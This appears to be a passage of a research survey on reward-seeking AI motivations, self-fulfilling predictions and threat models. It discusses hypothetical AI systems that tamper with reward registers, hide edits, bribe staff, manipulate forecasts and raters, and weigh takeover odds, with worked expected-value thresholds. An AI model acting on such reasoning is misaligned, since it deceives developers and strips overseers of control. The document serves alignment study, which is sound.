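actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence through deployment → long-run results

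"Influence" means how much a part of the model's computation affects the model's actions. "Deployment" is the period when the model is doing useful work. If a part of the computation led to actions that earned a high reward, training gives that part more influence. Mallen calls a part of the computation a motivation, or an X-seeker, if it favours actions that it expects to lead to some result X. We can predict whether training will strengthen an X-seeker by finding X on the graph and checking whether pursuing X would also increase the seeker's own influence.

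Passing tests raises both the reward recorded in the log files and the reward used in training, but the logged reward has no effect on training. Suppose a careful program would earn 0.8 on both. A system that wants a high number in the log, and can't edit it, will write the careful program, and training will strengthen it as much as any other system that earned 0.8. If it can edit the log, it might write a 1 there and leave the program half finished. If the half-finished program earns 0.2, training will use the 0.2 and tend to weaken the preference for a high logged number. The system could also finish the program and then edit the log. The edit wouldn't help it in training, and wouldn't hurt it unless someone noticed.

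Whether a model gains anything by editing the log depends on who reads it. If developers use logged scores to choose which version to release, the log affects deployment, and editing it could help the model.

Many of the other things a rating could mean are just as hard to tell apart. If the raters are careful and nobody can get at the database, all six preferences lead to good advice and earn the same reward, so training on reward doesn't favour one over another. Turner makes this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* with an agent rewarded for reaching a goal that happens to be the only red object around, so that selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects. A system's preference may stay hidden until it gains access to the database or becomes persuasive enough to fool its raters, and by then training may have ended.

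A false belief can also look like a preference for reward. Suppose a coding agent wants to write the code its developers want, but one of the tests is faulty and only a hard-coded answer will pass it. When the agent loses reward for honest code, the training update might make it care about passing tests. Mallen points out that the update might instead make the agent believe that developers want hard-coded answers. The two agents would behave alike until someone convinced them that developers don't want this, and then the agent with the false belief would stop hard-coding answers.

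A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. In a later essay on his website, TurnTrout, Turner notes that a model which writes about getting higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, copying how people write about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else. He proposes watching what a system does when it has to choose between getting reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without reward. To call a system a reward optimiser in his strict sense, he also wants to see it try to influence the reward signal itself. A system that hard-codes the answers to its tests may only want the tests to pass.

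### Seeking reward, return or influence

Mallen calls a system a fitness-seeker if its final goal is influence through deployment or something that comes shortly before that influence on the graph. The reward-seeker is the best-known kind. Redwood Research gives the example of a system that wants the reward actually used in training and finds a bug that lets it overwrite that number. The system would overwrite it even if its code failed the tests and the logged reward stayed low.

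A slightly different system wants a high *return* on its current action. In the simplest training methods, the update strengthens an action taken at step *t* in proportion to the return from that step onward:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Return therefore comes between reward and influence on the graph. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of the episode. Without discounting, every action's return then equals that reward, so a return-seeker behaves exactly like a reward-seeker.

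A return-seeker and a system that wants the shared final reward can behave differently if developers also score each action separately. Suppose an action would raise its own score by 0.3 but reduce the shared reward by 0.2. Its return rises by 0.1, so a return-seeker takes the action, while a system that wants the shared reward doesn't. Because a return-seeker's incentives can differ from one action to the next, it may or may not cooperate across a conversation to take over the reward system.

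Deployment-influence seekers want to be the ones doing the work after release, and they care about reward only when it helps with that. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a system high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that developers will respond by trying to train the behaviour away, while an influence-seeker should refuse so that it keeps looking well behaved. For the same reason, an influence-seeker might leave an unlocked reward register alone and focus on what the developers think of it.

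Schemers, in Mallen's sense, want something that comes after deployment on the graph, such as large numbers of paperclips decades from now, and seek influence as a means to it. *Kludges* have several narrower motives, such as passing tests in one setting and scoring well with the reward model in another, that together earn a high reward. Some of these motives may concern only the model's own actions, and so give it no reason to influence anyone. Mallen also mentions a "wireheader", which cares about patterns of activity inside its own network that training has tied to success. It would choose to enter an experience machine, a device that supplies pleasant illusions, like the agents that use Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

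### One pull or several

Writers often treat caring about raters, evaluators and reward channels as a single thing. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether capable agents will always find ways to shortcut their reward signal, and distinguish several kinds of tampering. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses a broad definition: a system seeks reward to the extent that its beliefs about the grader, the reward signal or the oversight process guide what it does. This includes systems that want approval for its own sake and those that want it to protect some other goal. The definition is sensible for researchers who want to detect all such systems, but it groups together systems that would do quite different things to the people and machines around them.

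A system that wants the rater's sincere approval needs a rater who can think and who believes the work is good. It has reason to do good work and to hide its mistakes, but no direct use for the password to the ratings database. A system that wants only the button for a high rating to be pressed doesn't need the rater to believe the work is good. A system that wants a high number stored in the database doesn't need a rater if it can write the number itself.

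In an example from Hear This Idea's interview with Cohen, a person types in how satisfied they are, and the typed number becomes an agent's reward. If the agent believes its reward depends on the person's actual satisfaction, it has a reason not to take over the world, because the person might be unhappy about it. If it believes only the typed number counts, the person's unhappiness matters only if it affects that number.

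The same precautions won't work against all of these systems. Locking the database would hinder a system that wanted a high stored number, but it wouldn't stop another from misleading the raters. Better-informed raters would be harder to mislead, but they would do little to stop the first system from changing the number if the lock were weak.

The claims about raters' beliefs, raters' conduct, the machinery that handles the numbers, and the developers who decide what to deploy can each be true of some systems and false of others. A system that wanted only the quality that ratings measure would have no special interest in any of these things, though it might still seek power to do its work better, as Cohen says of an agent that trusts the number on the magic box. All of these systems would have some reason to avoid being stopped before they got what they wanted, but so would a system that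 wanted paperclips. To show that a system that wants high ratings would tamper with its reward register, one has to show that it wants the number there, or that changing the number is a good way to get what it wants.

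## Preferring a text, and predictions that make themselves true

A preference about text can be about something that isn't physical. "Cool the burn under running water" is a sequence of six words. A leaflet may carry one copy in ink, and a server may hold another as a pattern of charges. Shredding the leaflet or wiping the server wouldn't change the sequence, just as rubbing a 7 off a blackboard doesn't change the number seven.

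A system could therefore rank sequences without wanting anything to happen. An editor may think "Cool the burn under running water" is better than "Put butter on it" without wanting anyone to print either. The ranking becomes a preference about the world only when somebody wants a copy of the better sequence to exist in a particular place, such as the next message, the file that stores the conversation or every screen in a hospital. Critics of the hopeful argument point out that these copies are physical things. The sequences themselves are abstract, and some programs do all their planning with abstract objects.

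### A chess engine in a room

A chess position is abstract in the same way, since the same position can exist on a wooden board and in a computer's memory. A chess engine works out which positions each legal move could lead to, scores them, and plays the move with the best prospects. The AI alignment website Arbital's article *Consequentialist cognition* counts such a program as a consequentialist over a narrow domain, because it chooses moves for their expected results. Those results are always other chess positions. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) contrasts the chess program AlphaZero, which has to construct each future board explicitly, with expert players, who can think about a board's overall structure and ignore the details.

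The engine's moves also have physical effects. They warm the processor, light up pixels and sometimes annoy the opponent. Suppose two moves lead to equally good positions, but one is so humiliating that the opponent will unplug the computer. The engine can't take this into account, because its search represents only positions in the game.

*Chess bots do not have goals* lists other things an engine would do if it were trying to win in the ordinary sense, such as objecting to illegal moves, setting traps for weaker players and looking for more games. The essay argues that many different preferences look like "trying to win" as long as we consider only legal moves. Few of them still look like that in the real world, and training on legal moves doesn't favour those few. A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, replied that chess engines do pursue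 goals, but are safe because they have so few possible outputs that people could check them all in advance. The essay's author answered that the narrowness of the training matters more, since a language model could learn to play chess well without acquiring any desire to win.

Two hypothetical versions of a chess engine suggest that what the search covers matters more than how many outputs the engine has. The first still has only its legal moves, perhaps thirty in a typical position, but its search now covers the opponent's mood, and it counts a resignation as a win. It therefore has a reason to play moves that bore or humiliate people into resigning. The second has a robot arm, which gives it many more outputs, but its search still covers only chess positions, so it has no reason to use any of those outputs on the opponent. Having few outputs limits how much harm the first engine can do,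 but it still has a reason to manipulate the opponent.

Systems that learn by trial and error are an exception. An engine might adjust its search habits according to how well they have worked. One habit might happen to crash other programs on the same computer, which would free memory and let the engine search deeper. The engine would then play better, so the habit would get stronger, even though nothing in the engine represents the other programs. Arbital calls systems "pseudoconsequentialist" when they act roughly as if they were choosing actions for their results but are only repeating what worked before. Its example is a program that plays Pong with no explicit model of what happens when the paddle moves.

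### One word and three preferences

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes makes a distinction that covers both the ordinary engine and the exception. Every step of a running algorithm has effects inside the algorithm, which would be the same if the computer were in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. A step may also have effects that pass through the outside world. Byrnes calls processing "4th-wall-breaking" if any step is more likely to happen because of its anticipated effects outside, and "within-universe" if none is. A physical robot that learns from reward is 4th-wall-breaking because it repeats movements that worked in the room, even if it makes no explicit predictions. The same kind of algorithm is within-universe if the robot and the room are both simulated.

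For a system that acts by planning, a preference about text seems to give it a reason to act on the world only if it represents three things:

- the copy it cares about, as something that could turn out one way or another;
- something other than its own choice of words that affects this copy;
- a way for its own actions to affect that other thing.

Suppose a language model has a preference about the word "cool" in its advice on burns.

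In the simplest case, the model wants to write "cool" as its next word. Like the woman who wants not to lie in her next sentence, it can do what it wants immediately. The model might know all about servers, filters and the people who run them, but this knowledge alone would give it no reason to influence them.

Now suppose the model wants "cool" to appear in the final record of the conversation, and a filter checks each sentence before the software stores it. The filter deletes 30% of sentences that contain medical instructions. A model that doesn't represent the filter will write the word once. A model that does might put the word in three such sentences. If the filter treats each one independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The model might also begin with "Cool question!", which isn't a medical instruction, or switch the filter off if it has the tools. It has no preference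 about what happens after the software stores the record.

The third preference is for the word to *stay* in the record. The company may delete old conversations after 30 days, a disk may fail, or an employee may tidy up the text. A model that represents these threats has a reason to prevent them, and that work never finishes. If the model cares about this particular record, it has to protect one file, but if any copy would do, it could keep backups in many places.

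A chess engine would need new concepts before it could have the second or third preference, but a language model that has read about filters and data centres already has most of them. Byrnes doubts that lacking these concepts is a perfect barrier, even for systems that start out modelling only their own domain. He points to people who began by modelling the world around them, came to suspect that it is a simulation, and then tried to influence whoever is running it. A predictor could also run into trouble if it imagined such a person in great detail and the imagined person found a way to interfere with the computer. Byrnes is mildly optimistic about preventing this but admits that he has no rigorous argument.

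### Guessing a text or causing it

A predictor receives a score for how closely its text matches another text that it sees only afterwards. Suppose its goal is to match that text. If the other text is a sentence that a journalist wrote in 2015, the predictor can only guess, because nobody can change what she wrote. But the training computer compares the guess with a stored copy of her sentence, and a predictor whose goal was to match the stored copy could overwrite it. If the other text is a headline she will write tomorrow, the predictor could also get her to write what it predicted.

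*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy, roughly, as a prediction that makes itself true. The paper defends the common suspicion of such prophecies, even though it is hard to fault a prediction that came true. Computer scientists use the broader term "performative prediction" for any prediction that affects its outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) mentions inflation forecasts that change what consumers do and crime forecasts that change where the police go.

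*Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, has an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable if the goal is accuracy. Hudson repeats an observation from earlier work that a dead person is easier to predict than a living one.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote a short story about self-fulfilling predictions in October 2019, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. The staff of a company that makes a general prediction machine argue about what it will do. An intern worries that once people act on the predictions, several answers could each be correct, and the machine will have to choose among them. For example, if everybody trusts the machine and it predicts a run on a bank, customers rush to withdraw their money, and if it predicts a quiet week, they don't. Both predictions are fixed points, meaning they are still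 accurate after people hear them.

A mathematician in the story replies that each update just moves the machine's answers closer to what happened, and doesn't choose among fixed points. The answers could therefore settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy, cycle or wander forever. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders profit from being right when others are wrong, so a trader who can cause a surprising event can profit by betting on it first. If parts of the machine competed in this way, they could gain by making the world *less* predictable to the other parts. Demski later said that he was very uncertain about all this and partly meant the ending to show that none of the characters had got it right.

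One reader of the story worked out a small case in which the machine has no aim at all. It can predict only A or B. After it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1% of the time. After it predicts B, B always happens. The machine doesn't know that its predictions have any effect. It estimates how often B occurs and predicts B that often. If it predicts B with frequency *p*, then B occurs with frequency

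*p* + 0.01 × (1 − *p*),

which is greater than *p* unless *p* is already 1. The estimate therefore creeps upward until the machine always predicts B. If developers refit the machine after each large batch of predictions, the share of A shrinks by about 1% per batch and halves after roughly 69 batches. So a prophecy can fulfil itself even though nothing in the machine represents that possibility, and seeing one come true doesn't show that the machine wanted it to.

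### Byrnes's manipulative predictor

Byrnes has described a predictor that manipulates people because of the way it searches for an answer. Its users ask it to fill in the name of a promising material for solar cells, then feed it articles about whatever material it names. It is choosing between pyrite and hematite. Articles about pyrite tend to be strange and confusing, while those about hematite are clear. If the predictor judges each answer by how coherent the whole story is, including the articles to come, it may say "hematite" because the articles would then be easier to predict.

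Suppose the predictor assigns "pyrite" a probability of 60% and "hematite" 40%. Any of 500 equally likely articles could follow "pyrite", but only one could follow "hematite". Each pyrite article then has a probability of 0.6 / 500, or 0.12%, while the hematite article has a probability of 40%. A predictor that outputs the most likely complete article therefore outputs "hematite". If it instead drew articles at random according to their probabilities, it would output "pyrite" 60% of the time, and hematite would gain no advantage from having a more predictable article. A commenter suggested this remedy, and Byrnes accepted that it works for a predictor whose probabilities are consistent. He still worried that a capable system might use rough rules of thumb, as people do, and give a likely answer too low a probability because it leads to something odd.

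In a stranger example, a predictor is working through a file it can't predict well. It writes a plea claiming that it will suffer unless somebody feeds it zeros. The plea is a terrible prediction of the next words in the file, but if a person gives in, the predictor can get the next thousand characters right. The plea is therefore worthwhile only if the predictor cares about its total score rather than its next score.

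### Training on text that already exists

The main counterargument is that ordinary training never rewards such a plea. Developers trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to guess the next word in documents that people had mostly written years before. Byrnes calls this "postdiction" because the answer is already fixed when the model guesses. Nothing the model writes can change the document. If the model guesses that the EU will pass a law on potatoes and the document has "corn" instead, the update makes "corn" more likely.

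Demski extended the argument to cases where a model could affect later data. Suppose it gives a slightly worse answer to one question in order to make the next one easy. The first update weakens whatever part of the network produced the worse answer. The second strengthens whatever answered the easy question well, but other parts can do that too, and the first update didn't weaken them. The manipulative part therefore loses influence relative to those parts. Reinforcement learning is different because it can strengthen an early action based on a later reward.

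These arguments give good reason to doubt that plain next-word training would produce a system that wants high accuracy, but a system that already wanted it would still welcome any chance to make later text easier to predict.

The first is that data often doesn't stay fixed. Byrnes imagines people who secretly watch a model's expectations about share prices. When it expects a price to rise, they buy, and the price goes up. When it expects a fall, they do nothing. The model's expectations of a rise therefore usually come true and its expectations of a fall often don't, so it gradually stops expecting falls. Byrnes suggests either not acting on the model's expectations or telling the model what people have done, so that it can learn why the price rose. Another way to break this feedback loop is to use a counterfactual oracle, which is scored only when nobody has read its prediction.

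Hudson lists four ways in which performative prediction could arise even if developers don't train for it. A model might learn to search for the prediction with the best expected score. Commercial competition might favour models whose predictions come true for any reason. A model trained only on old data might keep behaving the same way in a setting where people act on its predictions. Developers might use a training method that doesn't rely on small step-by-step updates.

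The second reply concerns self-models. A predictor can't plan a self-fulfilling prophecy without knowing something about its own influence, and one optimistic view is that it will treat itself like any other object. It might know that a certain metal box makes predictions without treating the box as itself. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, this might not be enough to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies. The predictor could believe from experience that the box's predictions always seem to come true. It would then have a reason to work out what the box will predict and give the same answer.

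One commenter showed how odd the result could be. Suppose the predictor believes that the box makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. If the answer is "not very", they will take less care of those records and keep more on paper, which requires paperclips. The predictor therefore expects the box to give the lowest probability that would prove correct once the person heard it. Since that number would prove correct, the predictor gives it too. This makes its mistaken belief about the box true, even though the predictor has no goal of producing paperclips.

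The third reply comes from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, who argued with Byrnes about whether a trained predictor could end up with real-world aims that training never rewarded. Hubinger thought it could, because a model with such aims might be the simplest one that does well in training. Byrnes answered that planning in the real world doesn't help a model guess text that already exists, so a model that couldn't plan this way would be simpler still and would score just as well. Hubinger thought such planning may require nothing beyond the abilities a good predictor already needs, such as modelling the world and searching through strategies. They didn't settle this. The systems that companies sell today have also had a lot of reinforcement learning in addition to next-word training, so Byrnes's answer covers only part of their training.

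### The forecast that costs the most lives

Hudson's example of an intensive-care unit shows how a forecaster whose only goal is accuracy can have a reason to influence other people's decisions. The hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the real risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

No forecast is right, because the forecast determines whether the patients get extra care. If the forecaster predicts that 90% will die, they get the care and only 20% die. If it predicts 20%, they don't get the care and 90% die. A forecaster that learns from the latest results keeps swinging from one side of the threshold for extra care to the other.

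The least inaccurate forecast is the one with the lowest average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where a death counts as 1 and a survival as 0. If the forecast is *f* and the real risk turns out to be *p*, that average is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

| Forecast | Extra care | Patients who die | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
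| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

The best forecast is exactly 70%, the closest the forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the extra care. It leads to 70 more deaths per hundred patients than a forecast of 71%. The forecaster need not wish the patients any harm. Part of the problem is the hospital's rule that the forecast decides the treatment. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that systems whose predictions steer the world place new responsibilities on deployers, developers and regulators.

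The hospital could ask for two forecasts instead, one for each treatment, and choose the treatment with the lower predicted risk. The honest forecasts are 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The hospital would then give extra care, and the forecaster's average error would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. But if the forecaster says 90% without extra care and 95% with it, the hospital withholds the care, 90% of the patients die as predicted, and the average error is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Nobody checks the false figure, because nobody gets the extra care. A 2010 result shows that, with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision-maker ends up with the option they would prefer if they knew the truth.

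### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy is to use two or more forecasters and make their scores add up to zero. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others:

*S*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ − (sum of the others' *s*) / (*n* − 1).

Here *s* is an ordinary accuracy score for the option that the decision-maker chose, and *n* is the number of forecasters. If two forecasters are both honest, each scores zero whether or not the patients get extra care. Steering the hospital towards the more predictable treatment would raise both forecasters' accuracy scores equally, so neither would gain from it.

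The hospital also needs a rule for disagreements. In the simplest version, it uses the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose both forecasters falsely say that 95% of patients will die with extra care. If one switched to the honest figure of 20%, the hospital would give the care. The honest forecaster's average error would be 0.16. Its rival's would be (0.95 − 0.2)² + 0.16, or about 0.72, so the honest forecaster would win by about 0.56, and the joint lie isn't stable. A forecaster that exaggerated the benefits of the worse treatment would lose in the same way, because the hospital would choose that treatment and expose the error.

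Hudson proves that honest forecasting is an equilibrium under these rules and that every equilibrium leads to the best option. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind works, and he concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The options must be specific, because a forecaster asked only about "extra care" could still influence which kind the patients get. The decision-maker can handle a long list of detailed options by repeatedly halving it, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons.

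Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. He deliberately trained the models in a way that rewarded influencing the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, the models became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, because they steered the choice towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving.

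In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum scoring between two slightly different versions of the same model reduced the manipulation faster and by more than removing the reward for it did.

The experiments are much simpler than a hospital setting, and Hudson says the method still needs testing in more complex settings with real data. The proofs assume that all forecasters have the same information and know the true probabilities. The two versions in the experiments sometimes disagreed, and this didn't make them dishonest, which is encouraging, but real forecasters could differ much more.

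The proofs also assume that nobody tampers with the scoring process. A forecaster that wanted a high number in its own record would still gain by editing the record. Competition would also let it raise its score by corrupting a rival's forecast, much as a model trained with GRPO could gain by sabotaging the other attempts in its group.

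## How strong the reason to seize the score is, and for how long

A system whose goal is a high score in its own record has some reason to take control of the record, just as a system whose goal is unlimited paperclips has some reason to take control of factories. The second reason can be far stronger and last much longer, because the paperclip system can always use another factory, while a system that aims for one high score may have no use for anything more once it has that score.

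How closely caring about a score resembles having a goal over world states depends mainly on how long the score counts, whether it has a maximum, and how reliably the system could seize it compared with earning it.

### How long the score counts

In an interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen describes a very short-sighted learner as one that picks each action to maximise only the next reward. An ordinary dog, he says, plans ahead, so it may walk into its trainer's room because treats come from there. A short-sighted dog could in theory learn the same tricks, but it wouldn't go looking for the trainer. Cohen and colleagues call this short-sightedness myopia, and discuss their concerns about it as a proposed remedy for tampering.

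Suppose an agent has seized its reward register and can write a 1 there at every step. At the start of each step it has a probability *h* of losing the register for good, perhaps because somebody pulls the plug, and after that it gets nothing. Its expected total over *N* steps is

(1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + … + (1 − *h*)^*N* = ((1 − *h*) / *h*) × (1 − (1 − *h*)^*N*).

Suppose *h* is 0.001. Over 10 steps, the agent expects about 9.945 of a possible 10, so perfect protection would add only about 0.055. Over a million steps, it expects about 999 of a possible million, so perfect protection would add about 999,001.

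The difference affects how much risk the agent should accept. Suppose it has one attempt at perfect protection and loses the register at once if the attempt fails. With 10 steps to go, it should try only if the chance of failure is below about 0.55%. With a million steps to go, it should try even if the chance of failure is 99.9%, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million is worth 1,000, slightly more than the 999 it already expects. A system that takes ten actions a second would get through a million steps in about 28 hours.

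An endless run of rewards doesn't necessarily make protection valuable. If the agent gives each reward 10% less weight than the one before, a perfectly safe register is worth 10 to it and the unprotected register is worth 9.90, so protection adds only 0.10.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an agent without such limits, one that maximises the sum of its expected rewards "from now to the end of times". The paper argues that the mere possibility of tampering later would give the agent strong reasons to preserve itself and deceive people now. This follows if the agent may still be collecting rewards when it gets the chance to tamper, but not if its last reward arrives before it could possibly reach the register.

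### Cohen's fortress

In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen argues that an advanced agent with a long future, once it had fooled its camera, could always use more energy to build an "ever-more-secure fortress" for its sensors, and always would. It would use extraordinary amounts of energy to reduce the remote chance of a comet strike. Under his assumptions, the agent would compete with people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

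Scarcity matters to the argument. Cohen told Motherboard, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*, that he would be extremely uncertain what would happen in a world with infinite resources. With finite resources, he thinks competition is unavoidable and people shouldn't expect to beat an opponent that can outfox them at every turn.

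The formula for the seized register shows how much each improvement in security would be worth.

| Chance of losing the register at each step | Expected total over 10 steps | Expected total over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.945 | 999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.995 | 9,999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.999 | 99,994 |
| 1 in 1 million | just under 10 | 632,120 |
| 1 in 10 million | just under 10 | 951,626 |
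| 1 in 100 million | just under 10 | 995,017 |

More security always raises the expected total, as Cohen says, but the gains eventually become small. Over a million steps, cutting the per-step risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million adds about 320,000. Cutting it from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion adds about 4,500, less than half a percent of the maximum.

Even a small gain can decide what an agent does if it has no other use for its resources. A system that wants paperclips has to choose between using steel for walls and using it for paperclips, but one that wants only its score, and already controls the register, gives up nothing by using all the steel for walls. In this respect, it might seek security more strongly than the paperclip-maker.

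The agent would need a different reason to stop, such as the risk of provoking people. Suppose it has reduced its chance of loss to 1 in 100 million per step. Further protection can add at most 4,983 to its expected total, so it shouldn't seize a power station if doing so carries more than a 0.5% chance of losing the register. Cohen's assumption that the agent would win any winnable contest largely removes this risk. His conclusion about food and energy therefore depends on the agent's ability to defeat people as well as on its desire for more protection.

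A penalty for losing something can have the same effect as a long stream of rewards. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) discusses an agent that runs car production and receives a penalty if anything breaches its protected core. If the penalty were huge, a sufficiently capable agent would divert all its resources from making cars to defending the core against natural disasters and human attackers. Suppose the steel for one car could instead reduce the chance of a breach by one in a million. The agent should make the car if the penalty equals the value of a thousand cars, but build the defences if it equals the value of a billion.

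### A ceiling on the total

The reward in Cohen's magic-box example never exceeds 1 at any step, but his argument still works because a million such rewards can add up to a million. A ceiling matters much more when it applies to all of the system's goals.

A system that cares only about one score between 0 and 1 might average 0.9 by working honestly. If it tried to take over the company that employs it, it would have a 1% chance of succeeding and would score 0 if it failed. The attempt is worth at most 0.01, so the system should keep working honestly. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible, and values each one equally, might produce a million through honest work and a trillion through a takeover. For this system, the same 1% chance is worth ten billion paperclips, so it should attempt the takeover.

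The ceiling can be gradual rather than a strict maximum on the number. A system may value each extra unit of reward less than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. In a discussion at Forethought of a proposal for risk-averse AIs, one of the proposal's proponents pointed out that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility.

For example, suppose *x* units of reward have a utility of *x* / (*x* + 1). Nine units are worth 0.9, and no amount is worth more than 1. An agent with this utility function that is sure of nine units should refuse any gamble, however large the prize, if it has less than a 90% chance of winning and would be left with nothing if it lost. An agent that values every unit equally would give up the nine units for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000.

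### When seizure beats honest work

Suppose a single task ends with a score of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Honest work succeeds with probability 0.9, and an attempt to seize the register succeeds with probability *q*. If the system can try only one, it should try to seize the register when *q* is greater than 0.9.

The threshold falls to zero if a failed attempt to overwrite the register goes unnoticed and the system can still do the work honestly. Its chance of getting a 1 is then *q* + 0.9 × (1 − *q*), which exceeds 0.9 whenever *q* is above zero, so even an attempt that is very unlikely to succeed is worth making if it has no downside.

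If developers respond to a failed attempt by recording a score of −*c*, seizure is worthwhile only when

*q* > (0.9 + *c*) / (1 + *c*).

A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 95%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 99%.

Even if a system seizes its score, people may later reverse it. In the appendices to her Cold Takes essay, Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, imagines a system called Alex that could bribe a company employee to change its reward, perhaps by helping the employee embezzle money. People would find this more alarming than subtle flattery, and if they discovered it later, they might retroactively give Alex a large negative reward. Cotra isn't sure that Alex would take the risk. If the bribe always works at first but has a 20% chance of later bringing a score of −1, it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is less than honest work.

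Later corrections can also extend how long a score counts. A system that cares about the number in today's training update no longer needs to protect it once the update has run, but a system that cares about its score after every correction has to protect the record for as long as anybody might revise it. If the chance of discovery were one in a thousand each day, the second system would have about a 31% chance of losing the score within a year.

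A longer horizon can even make seizure less attractive. Suppose honest work earns an average of 0.9 per step, while a seizure that is sure to succeed earns 1 per step until the agent loses the register, with the original risk of 0.001 per step. Seizure is better for runs of up to 213 steps. Over a million steps, honest work earns 900,000 and seizure earns about 999 on average. For seizure to be better over a run that long, the agent must be able to reduce the chance of loss to less than about 1 in 4.7 million per step.

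A short-sighted system may grab its reward clumsily, while a far-sighted one may behave well until it can keep the reward it takes. Redwood Research similarly expects systems that want reward only for the current episode to be noticeable at first. Such a system can't wait for a better opportunity, and it may not care whether people catch it after it gets the reward.

### Systems that are easy to satisfy

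Mallen thinks many score-seeking systems would have little reason to build anything like Cohen's fortress. Redwood Research calls a system satisfied if it wouldn't take any substantial risk of losing what it has in order to get more. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares the desire for reward with hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive, but it is compatible with being a good person, and most people steal food only if they have no honest way to eat.

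Mallen's main example is a version of Cotra's Alex that wants developers to calculate a training update with a reward of 1. Alex doesn't care whether they ever use the updated weights, so they lose almost nothing by giving it what it wants. It wouldn't exchange a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of a reward of 0.

When developers offer this reward in return for cooperation, Alex should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than about

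0.99 × the probability that the developers keep their promise.

If Alex is 95% sure the developers will keep their promise, the threshold is about 94%, but it falls below 50% if Alex is only 50% sure. A system that would be satisfied with very little can therefore still have a strong reason to rebel if it doubts that anyone will satisfy it. Mallen notes that an AI might reasonably distrust its own belief in a promise, since developers have so much influence over what it believes. It might also expect them to break the promise once they no longer need its trust. An overconfident AI could attempt a takeover even when its actual chance of success is well below the threshold.

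Some desires sound easy to satisfy but would require people to give up something substantial. For example, a system might want reward because reward gives it long-term power, or might want its own weights to do the company's most important work. Mixed motives are another difficulty. In a simplified case from Redwood Research, an AI's motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the AI has all the reward it wants, the ambitious part directs its behaviour, although the AI would still have that reward to lose if people caught it misbehaving.

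Cohen and Mallen are largely describing different preferences. Cohen's agent adds up rewards over a long future, so a tiny daily risk can deprive it of most of what it wants. Mallen's Alex wants one small thing and is nearly certain to get it, but would still prefer a 99.9% chance to a 99% chance if the improvement had no downside. If both systems could improve their odds without any risk, neither would have a reason to hold back, and the disagreement would disappear.

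### The length of an episode

A system that cares only about its current episode has a reason to seize the score only until that episode ends. The episode may be short, as when developers score a single answer. Redwood Research points out that an episode need not match one transcript. If developers train a model to review its own work and admit to cheating, they may score the admission separately from the work, which makes two episodes. They may also give one reward for the combined results of many transcripts, which makes them all one episode.

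A system that receives its reward after building one practice task for another model probably can't take enough actions in that time to take over from people. It has far more opportunity if it thinks a company's entire use of it over many months is one episode. Training that continues after release could encourage this belief if developers score each action by how much it contributes to the success of the whole deployment.

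A system might also care about less than a whole episode. A return-seeker cares only about its current action. Taking over with that action alone would be nearly impossible, so it would need its later selves to cooperate. Mallen takes little comfort from this because he thinks the arguments that cooperation would be difficult are fragile.

After release there may be no reward at all, and it is unclear what a reward-seeker would do then. It might act as though it were still in training. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that developers will use this conversation for training. Nothing it does can earn reward in the other 99% of cases, so it should pick the same action as it would if it were certain of being in training. Strong evidence that no reward is coming could remove even this reason to prefer one action over another. Redwood Research worries that the system might then reflect on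 what it wants and arrive at a longer-term goal.

### Caring about other episodes

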